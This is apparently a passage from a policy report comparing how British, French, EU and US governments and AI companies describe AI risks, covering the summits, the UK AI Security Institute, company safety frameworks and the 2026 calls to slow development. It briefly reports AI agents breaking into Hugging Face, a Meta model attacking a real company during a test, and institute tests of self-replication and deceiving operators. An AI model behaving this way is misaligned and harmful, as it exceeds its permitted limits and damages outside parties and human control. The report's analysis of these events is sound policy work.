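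On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. California's SB 53 does not require an external auditor, but the state can fine companies that break the law. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it; Trump called it "morally binding". Its measures come from corporate governance, where they protect shareholders against fraud and mismanagement, and they leave decisions about the risks to the companies.

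The day after the ceremony, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The commission and Clayton are likely to look for different dangers in the same models, and neither works mainly on civil rights.

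## Britain, France and the international AI summits

The British and French governments described the risks of AI differently in 2023, which suggests that there is no single European way of describing them. Britain's prime minister quoted a warning about extinction, while France's president worried that Europe would regulate technologies it no longer invented. Britain can also write its own rules for AI, whereas France is bound by the AI Act it helped to negotiate.

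### Why Sunak put frontier risk first

In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Sunak later recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Less than a week after the meeting, all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

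Sunak read that statement out in October 2023, in a speech at the Royal Society in London explaining his policy. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), the published text, describes a complete loss of control as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and tells people not to lose sleep over it. Sunak argued that leaders still had to act despite the uncertainty, because the consequences would be so serious. Bostrom reasons about probability and severity in the same way, but Sunak did not appeal to trillions of future people. He added that many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning, but that only governments could properly assess risks to national security and companies should not be "marking their own homework".

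Concern about the most advanced AI models also suited a government that did not want to regulate. Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate because it favoured innovation by default and because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet understood. In a white paper that March, his ministers had already decided to leave most uses of AI to existing regulators. The bodies that enforce equality and data-protection law would therefore deal with a biased hiring tool, but no public body was testing the newest models. Sunak put £100 million into a taskforce to do that, and expected leadership in safety to attract jobs and investment.

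Sunak's reasons had little to do with any British tradition of thinking about risk, and two of the three executives he met ran Californian companies. Not everyone in Britain agreed with him. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that he still focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harms AI was already causing. More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and other organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter shortly before his summit.

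### From "safety" to "security"

Sunak's AI Safety Institute had a wider brief than his speech might suggest. Officials set it out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), where they gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. They expected its early tests to cover four areas:

- abilities that help criminals or hostile states, for instance in hacking or in making biological and chemical weapons;
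- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

The institute was not a regulator. It would not certify any system as safe or decide whether a company could release one.

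Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

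The 2023 paper contradicts Kyle, since it listed bias and discrimination among the institute's initial priorities. Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent their time, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been on security from the start. But ministers had publicly assigned the institute work on bias, and they were now publicly removing it. Kyle told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through a competition for ways to reduce it and work on AI assurance, which means checking that a system does what its supplier claims.

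The institute continued to study loss of control after its change of name. Kyle announced the new name in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He said his scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and they published results on this in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on the institute's tests of self-replication had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute noted that the models would probably still fail in real conditions and that it had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. It had also continued to study political persuasion, which the 2023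 paper partly treated as an effect on society.

Kyle added a team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute's stated concerns now also include fraud. Both harms already have identifiable victims, so the renamed institute does not deal only with future harms. Ministers kept in its brief the harms that a criminal, a hostile state or an uncontrolled machine might cause, which include voice-cloning scams but not the rejection of applicants by biased programs.

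The AI Now Institute, the American research centre that had lobbied Brussels over general-purpose models, saw a different danger in the change. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. The institute read the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where weaknesses in the models could themselves threaten national security.

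Washington renamed its own institute in a similar way four months later, but the American commerce secretary, unlike Kyle, did not name loss of control as a concern. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's allocation at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget.

### The debate on a British AI law

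Britain still has no general law on AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Ministers planned a short bill requiring those companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. They postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Kyle then promised a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* found no bill and no consultation about 20 months after the government first said it would legislate.

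Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, blames a "Washington effect", in which American caution about new laws discourages other governments from passing them. Britain may also have a domestic reason, since the institute's influence depends on seeing models early and companies grant that access voluntarily. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), Cavanaugh and Singer note that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and describe such access as useful for both security and growth. Relying on voluntary access gives the government some reason to avoid antagonising the companies, although a law could also guarantee that access.

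The incidents of summer 2026 strengthened the case for legislation. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain might regulate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (IBTimes UK). On 8 September a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about human extinction from AI, drafted the bill. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

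Sobel's bill covers any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to the definition quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids the question of what intelligence is. But officials would have to recognise the ability before anybody had built the system, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources somebody could use to develop one.

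Other parliamentarians want different laws. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill because of AI's threats to human rights. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to address statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience. Ministers rejected a single regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. By October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

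Burnham gave a stronger warning on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing the point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute saying that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it. The institute had added that it was "highly uncertain" about this. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the companies to be transparent (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The legislation he promised was the cybersecurity bill, which mainly regulates the organisations that attackers might target, such as hospitals and energy suppliers.

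Burnham said his warning came partly from conversations with the laboratories, but unlike von der Leyen in 2025, he could also cite a public body that tests the models itself. That body still depends on the laboratories for access. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning Burnham, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

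### France: investment and sovereignty

French AI policy began from a fear of missing out. In March 2024 a national commission chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, delivered *AI: Our Ambition for France*. The commission wanted to counter the demonising of AI without idealising it, and expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic jump in growth. It worried more that France would fall behind economically and come to depend on systems built elsewhere. It asked for €5 billion a year for five years, much of it for skills, computing power and French companies.

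Catastrophic risk was a minor part of this programme, and none of the 25 recommendations was mainly about loss of control. This may be partly because the commission's members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has long dismissed fears of extinction, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. But the commission did propose a world AI organisation to evaluate and supervise AI systems, a more ambitious institution than any Sunak had asked for.

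Emmanuel Macron took a similar position. In December 2023, a few weeks after France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, he complained that Europe was about to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent. In February 2025 he announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI, and advertised the country's nuclear electricity to companies that wanted to build data centres. For Macron, sovereignty means that Europeans should own some of the models and machines they rely on. Sovereignty can be a safety argument, since a country that cannot build or inspect a system has little say over how it behaves, but he mostly presents it as an economic and political one.

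France also set up a national institute for AI evaluation and *sécurité* in early 2025. The institute sits under the prime minister's office for national security and coordinates existing public laboratories. French speakers commonly use *sécurité* for both "safety" and "security", so a change of name like Britain's would have been hard to express in French.

Some groups in France campaign against the present harms of AI, including harms they attribute to the state. In October 2024 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International and other organisations went to France's highest administrative court over an algorithm that the family-benefits agency uses to decide which claimants to investigate. They argued that it discriminates against poor and disabled people. The case is much closer to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than to anything in the commission's report. France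 therefore has the kind of rights movement people associate with Europe, but that movement does not set the government's priorities.

### Four summits

The host governments chose each summit's title and much of its agenda, so these give some idea of how each host wanted others to see AI.

| Summit | Main themes | Declaration | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse of frontier models, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, Britain and France |
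| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and France |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation, trust, governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | About 60 countries, including France, China and India, and the EU, but not the United States or Britain |
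| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access to AI, skills, development, trusted AI | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China, Britain and France |

In the declaration from the Bletchley summit, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "catastrophic" harm and that there might be "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The AI Act's recital on systemic risk uses almost the same phrase about control, which EU legislators attributed to "international approaches". The EU therefore very probably took its wording on loss of control from a summit called by a non-EU government. The declaration also mentions bias, privacy and human rights. Governments and companies agreed to work together on testing, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

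Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, gave a speech at the US embassy in London during the summit. She called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that needed global action. Besides her question about the woman threatened with deepfakes, she asked whether it was not also "existential" for a patient to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or for a family to see a young father wrongly jailed after biased face recognition. Her emphasis on people already being harmed contrasted with the British host's focus on risks to humanity.

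In their declaration at the Seoul summit, leaders gave equal priority to safety, innovation and inclusion, although MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, writes that the summit concentrated on safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns". The summit's most practical result was a set of voluntary commitments by 16 companies, including Mistral and the Chinese firm Zhipu. They promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

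### Two readings of Paris

Macron changed the emphasis in Paris, saying that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports that von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public money for AI and that companies promised another €150 billion.

JD Vance, Harris's successor, attacked the earlier agenda. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised European rules on online platforms and data, and insisted that American AI would be free of ideological bias. He also said people should be suspicious when large established companies ask for safety regulation, because the rules might mainly benefit those companies.

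The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final statement, apparently for different reasons. Vance thought there was too much talk of safety. The British government said that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, which took this as a hint that Britain would follow America towards unregulated innovation. British officials also complained that the statement did not deal adequately with one part of safety, national security.

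Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley for dealing with existential risk. Stuart Russell said that innovation was impossible without safety. MacCarthy, an American academic, agreed with them that the summit had turned away from existential risk, but he was delighted. He regards extinction as a science-fiction fear that distracts people from genuine dangers, and his only regret was that the United States and Britain had not confirmed the shift by signing the summit's statement.

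MacCarthy's list of genuine dangers starts with amateurs making chemical or biological weapons and continues with disinformation and cyberattacks. These are not mainly the dangers of the present-harm framing, and he would keep most of what the British institute tests. He also wants such institutes to examine bias, and thought it would be unfortunate if governments downgraded it along with extinction risk. Days after the Paris summit, Kyle downgraded bias and kept loss of control, roughly the reverse of what MacCarthy had hoped.

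The statement gives both sides less support than they claimed. It lists safety as one of many qualities that AI should have. MacCarthy quotes a passage about making innovation "thrive" as proof of the summit's priority, but this is one of six priorities, and the same passage also calls for avoiding market concentration. The others include narrower digital divides, better jobs and sustainability. The statement contains much of the vocabulary used by critics of corporate power, but it sets no binding rules and holds no company responsible for anything. Tegmark and Russell were right that the diplomatic effort on extreme risks had lost momentum, but people worried about discrimination gained little from this.

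The New Delhi summit continued in this direction and emphasized access to AI for poorer countries. The United States signed the declaration this time, although its delegation said it totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was voluntary and general enough for both supporters and opponents of global governance to sign. Macron called for protecting children from digital abuse and defended Europe as both safe and open to investment.

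Extreme risk returned as a diplomatic subject in 2026. In April, after the British institute tested Mythos, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers", including France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By November, Hinton was warning the EU's leaders in Dublin about human control, and Burnham was promising to make it the main subject of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

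Burnham wants that group to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts check their work. His fourth principle is that AI should do good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Discrimination is not one of the four principles, though a government could bring it under the last one. The compact will need the agreement of the United States, whose president has dismissed international guardrails. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham also admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. His officials intend to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

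## How companies in the two regions talk about risk

Sunak, von der Leyen and Burnham all cited statements by AI executives as one reason for their warnings. The companies also describe risks in their own documents, and the dangers they mention vary considerably by type of document.

### Safety frameworks and usage policies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a safety framework, which is a plan for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. The company picks a few dangers and decides, for each one, what a model would have to be able to do before the danger became serious. It then tests new models for those abilities. The companies revise these documents often. In their 2025 versions they covered the following dangers:

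| Company | Framework | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that can do AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that can improve itself |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; AI research; harmful manipulation; models that could undermine human control |
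| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |

AI research is on these lists because a model that can do the work of the people who build models might let a company improve its systems faster than anyone can check them.

In April 2025, OpenAI explained how it decides which risks its framework covers. Each risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and the harm must be either instantaneous or irreparable. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets much lower thresholds. Discrimination by a hiring program is plausible and measurable, but it fails at least two of the conditions because employers discriminated long before AI existed and a court can order compensation. Under such a framework, discrimination could not delay a model's release,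 however many people it affected. Silva found the same gap in most other frameworks.

AI companies discuss discrimination, privacy and work mostly outside their safety frameworks. They often report tests for bias in the "system card" that they publish with a new model, but a poor score has no fixed consequence. They also publish usage policies, which forbid customers from using a model for purposes such as harassment or fraud. These policies make the customer responsible, whereas a safety framework limits what the company may release.

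*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers from Stanford, Virginia Tech and other institutions, compares 16 usage policies from nine developers with eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China. The researchers read the documents line by line, listed 314 categories of risk and grouped them under 45 broader ones.

The researchers combined the company policies into 13 sets, all of which dealt with harassment, privacy and crime. Only six explicitly covered the unsafe use of AI to run other systems without a person in charge. None covered harm to workers, such as worse jobs or intrusive surveillance, although Biden's executive order did. Developers may have left this out because banning it would restrict customers who are employers.

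European and American government documents were closer than the usual contrast suggests. Of the 45 broader categories, the researchers found 23 in the AI Act and the EU's data-protection law, but only seven in the AI Act's mandatory rules. For Biden's order, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another.

The researchers counted every combination of a discriminatory act and one of 20 protected characteristics as a separate category, which produced 60 of the 314 categories on the list. They did something similar for privacy and got 72. These two subjects make up 42 per cent of the list because of this counting method, so their share is weak evidence of how much anyone worried about them.

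The two European developers in the sample had little in common. Stability AI, a London company known for its image generator, covered more than 70 per cent of the broader categories and was the only developer that explicitly banned sexual images made without consent. The researchers attributed the ban to its product, since companies that make only language models have less reason to mention such images. Mistral, the French developer, had no specific prohibitions on societal risks such as political manipulation or defamation and relied on a general ban on illegal content. It did forbid customers to deny events such as the Holocaust, which is a crime in France.

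These counts describe policies in 2024, when they were already changing. OpenAI, for example, had just removed its explicit ban on military uses. The researchers also deliberately left out safety frameworks, which Silva's newer comparison covers. The usage policies focus mainly on abusive and criminal customers, and the frameworks almost entirely on weapons, hacking and runaway research, so reading only one type of document would give a misleading picture of what the laboratories fear.

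### The warnings of September 2026

AI lab staff have used much stronger language in public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. His posts accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

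Coxon insisted that the fear inside the laboratories was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted in private that they were afraid. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* also reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to race because somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He hoped that American laboratories could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

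Coxon's evidence has limits. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried that growing pressure to win would make people skip steps in overseeing the models. He had also left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had no stake in making that company's technology sound powerful. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). These statements make it likely that at least some of the staff sincerely fear a disaster, but they give outsiders much less evidence of how probable it is.

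Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It lists the risks of AI as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The list leaves out discrimination and privacy, but it is not purely existential, since it includes economic disruption.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he believed had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was his alarm at the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He supports this forecast mainly by extrapolating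 from one incident and the recent pace of progress.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have. They check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
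2. Laboratories in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to study current models, which he called a "gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. The campaign group Eumans points out in Eunews that he would let democratic laboratories slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows.

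In November, Amodei (2026) took a firmer position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He wants a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff with it, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work will make AI turn out well. Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic's race to the top drives other companies to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

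### American companies that disagreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the subject had dominated recent discussions at his company, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic would, and later stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that their companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* also counts Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who favoured slowing down.

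Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports a post in which he argued that each laboratory already has good reasons to work at a safe pace. He said that customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company is liable if its systems cause harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg backed independent evaluators, which he called good industry practice. He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to products for people, and that other laboratories could do the same instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement".

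Zuckerberg and Amodei agreed that alignment matters and disagreed mostly about who should decide when to slow down. Zuckerberg's reliance on customers has a weakness, because a runaway agent may harm people who never bought it, as happened to Hugging Face. Meta had a similar problem in early August, when its Muse Spark 1.1 model attacked a real company during a test, according to Punto Informatico. Also in August, Zuckerberg wrote that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage American leadership, though he evidently thought a delay of several months was acceptable if Meta chose it.

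Others rejected the warning altogether. Jensen Huang, who ran the chip maker Nvidia until November 2026, called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). He saw no need to choose between speed and safety. The investor Marc Andreessen had gone further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he accused of demoralising society, and claimed that slowing AI down would cause deaths that the technology could have prevented. Andreessen invests in many young technology companies, so he has an obvious interest in that view, though he may also believe it.

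### Mistral's changing argument

Mistral is the only European company near the frontier, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has long doubted warnings of catastrophe. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI.

He developed the criticism in February 2026, in interviews with French media during the New Delhi summit. According to a Greek report, Ta Nea's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε»* (2026), he called warnings of existential risk mostly a calculated distraction and the scenarios science fiction. He said the real danger was AI's enormous influence on how people think and vote. He thought products such as ChatGPT and Grok could be used to control thought, and warned of an information oligopoly run by a few American companies. He added that the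 people warning about extinction were the ones who owned these tools.

Mensch's argument is an unusual version of the present-harm framing. He named a danger to democracy, blamed it on the concentration of power and proposed a European alternative, which his own company sells. Mistral's chatbot could also influence voters, so his argument supports having several suppliers more than it supports trusting Mistral.

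Mistral's public statements changed a few months later. When Pope Leo XIV called for the "disarming" of AI, Mensch answered that Europe could not disarm while its adversaries were using the technology. In the same week, Guillaume Lample, Mistral's co-founder and chief scientist, said that general AI or superintelligence would probably arrive very soon and that Europe had to have access to it, as tportal's *Šef europskog AI diva proturječi Papi* reports in Croatian. Lample was thinking of cures for cancer, and expecting superintelligence doesn't mean expecting it to be dangerous, but he had accepted a premise of the existential-risk argument that Mensch had mocked two years earlier.

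In September, Mistral's Mensch answered Amodei's call to slow down with "Don't pace", according to TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l'appello a rallentare di Amodei*. Mistral accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to "consolidate their market position", in a statement quoted in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026). It added that the risks had been clear for months. Boursorama reported that when EU leaders met in Dublin in November, Mistral still saw the calls for a slowdown as a tactic to protect the American lead and wanted Europe to redouble its efforts.

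On 29 September Mensch told the American broadcaster CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", so companies need systems to contain them. Constantin (2026) adds in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral supplies its business customers with monitoring for this purpose.

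By then Mensch no longer dismissed every warning about control as science fiction. He accepted that agents can behave unexpectedly and treated this as an engineering fault for which particular companies were responsible. His account of the break-ins is plausible, since better containment would have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. But it leaves largely unanswered Amodei's other worry, that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can build ways to contain it. Mensch expected Mistral's next model to close the gap with the American laboratories "very significantly", which would give his company the same problem.

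Mistral has published much less than its American rivals about the dangers of frontier models. At the Seoul summit, it promised to publish its risk limits. In 2025 METR, a Californian AI evaluator, found twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and Mistral was not one of them. That July, Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a written framework for any model with systemic risk. Signatories send the framework to the AI Office but do not always have to publish it, so Mistral may have done more safety work than the public can see. For now, outsiders cannot compare its thresholds with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

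### Other European companies

Other European firms were just as unreceptive in September. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving" and a way to keep customers dependent. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German developer, feared that "arbitrary thresholds" separating big laboratories from newcomers would discourage open innovation. Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, told Loeve and colleagues that the debate was irrelevant to European firms because they first had to catch up.

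Uljan Sharka of the Italian company Domyn, who had dismissed Coxon's post as ridiculous, said Europe should develop AI even faster, but safely, according to 24 Chasa. Domyn makes models for customers in regulated industries, who need to satisfy supervisors, so strict rules threaten it less than they threaten a company selling chatbots to the public. Clément Delangue, who runs the French-American company Hugging Face, also wanted AI to accelerate but supported Amodei's embedded evaluators, although his company had been the victim of the July break-in.

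In October some of these companies argued against people who thought Europe should abandon frontier models. Mensch and the chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, both saw dependence as the danger. Mensch warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it abandoned these models, and DeepL's chief executive said "we need our own models" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

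In both regions, large companies that mainly build AI into other products describe risk more calmly. SAP, the German maker of business software, bases its AI ethics policy on principles from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which include non-discrimination, privacy and human oversight. Siemens talks about "industrial-grade" AI, meaning systems reliable enough for factories and power grids. IBM, in the United States, similarly lists explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy as the marks of trustworthy AI. All three sell to businesses that must answer to their own customers and regulators when a system makes a mistake.

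### Region or market position

Every European executive quoted here who addressed the call for a slowdown either opposed it or thought Europe had more urgent things to do. But no independent European company leads the market, so these answers might come from their companies being behind and have little to do with region.

In this small sample, a company's commercial position predicts its attitude to a slowdown better than its region does. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI were at the front and favoured pacing. The heads of Meta, which was still catching up, and Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone who builds large models, rejected a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London for an American owner, also favoured pacing, and his company was another of the leaders. Zuckerberg and Mensch gave similar answers although they work in different regions,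 and both their companies were behind. Musk is harder to fit into this pattern, since he agreed with Amodei while xAI was spending heavily to compete with him.

Regional differences are clearer in what executives say a slowdown would lead to. Zuckerberg and Mensch each appealed to his own government's main worry. Zuckerberg warned about losing American leadership to foreign models, while Mensch talks about Europe's dependence on American ones.

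A company's market position is a much poorer guide to whether its executives believe in the danger at all. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. A Semafor columnist recalls that many senior figures in AI were already worried when he wrote a book about the subject in 2019, before they had products worth advertising. Some may have founded or joined safety-minded laboratories because of this worry, in which case the belief came before the commercial interest.

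Amodei's view of slowing AI development changed as his company moved into the lead. He now writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. That explanation is reasonable, but a leading company would also benefit from a slower race, and his essays alone cannot show how much each consideration influenced him.

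Meta may provide a better test of whether market position affects a company's interest in pacing. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reports that Meta's Muse models had reached the frontier by mid-October, but still describes Zuckerberg as an accelerationist. If market position is what matters, he should become more interested in pacing once Meta has a lead to protect.

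## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Mistral's Arthur Mensch repeated an old complaint in February 2026 when he called warnings of existential risk a distraction. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing current issues. One said that such stories are easy to talk about because they make vivid thought experiments, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

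The attention claim, as a general thesis, is that talk of extinction takes concern, coverage or money away from present harms. As an argument it has four steps:

1. The public, journalists, governments and donors have limited attention and money.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of what they have for AI.
3. Without such talk, they would have given that share to present harms.
4. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

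Attention and money are limited, but it is hard to know how people would otherwise have used them. An editor who drops an article about extinction may replace it with one about football rather than one about present harms.

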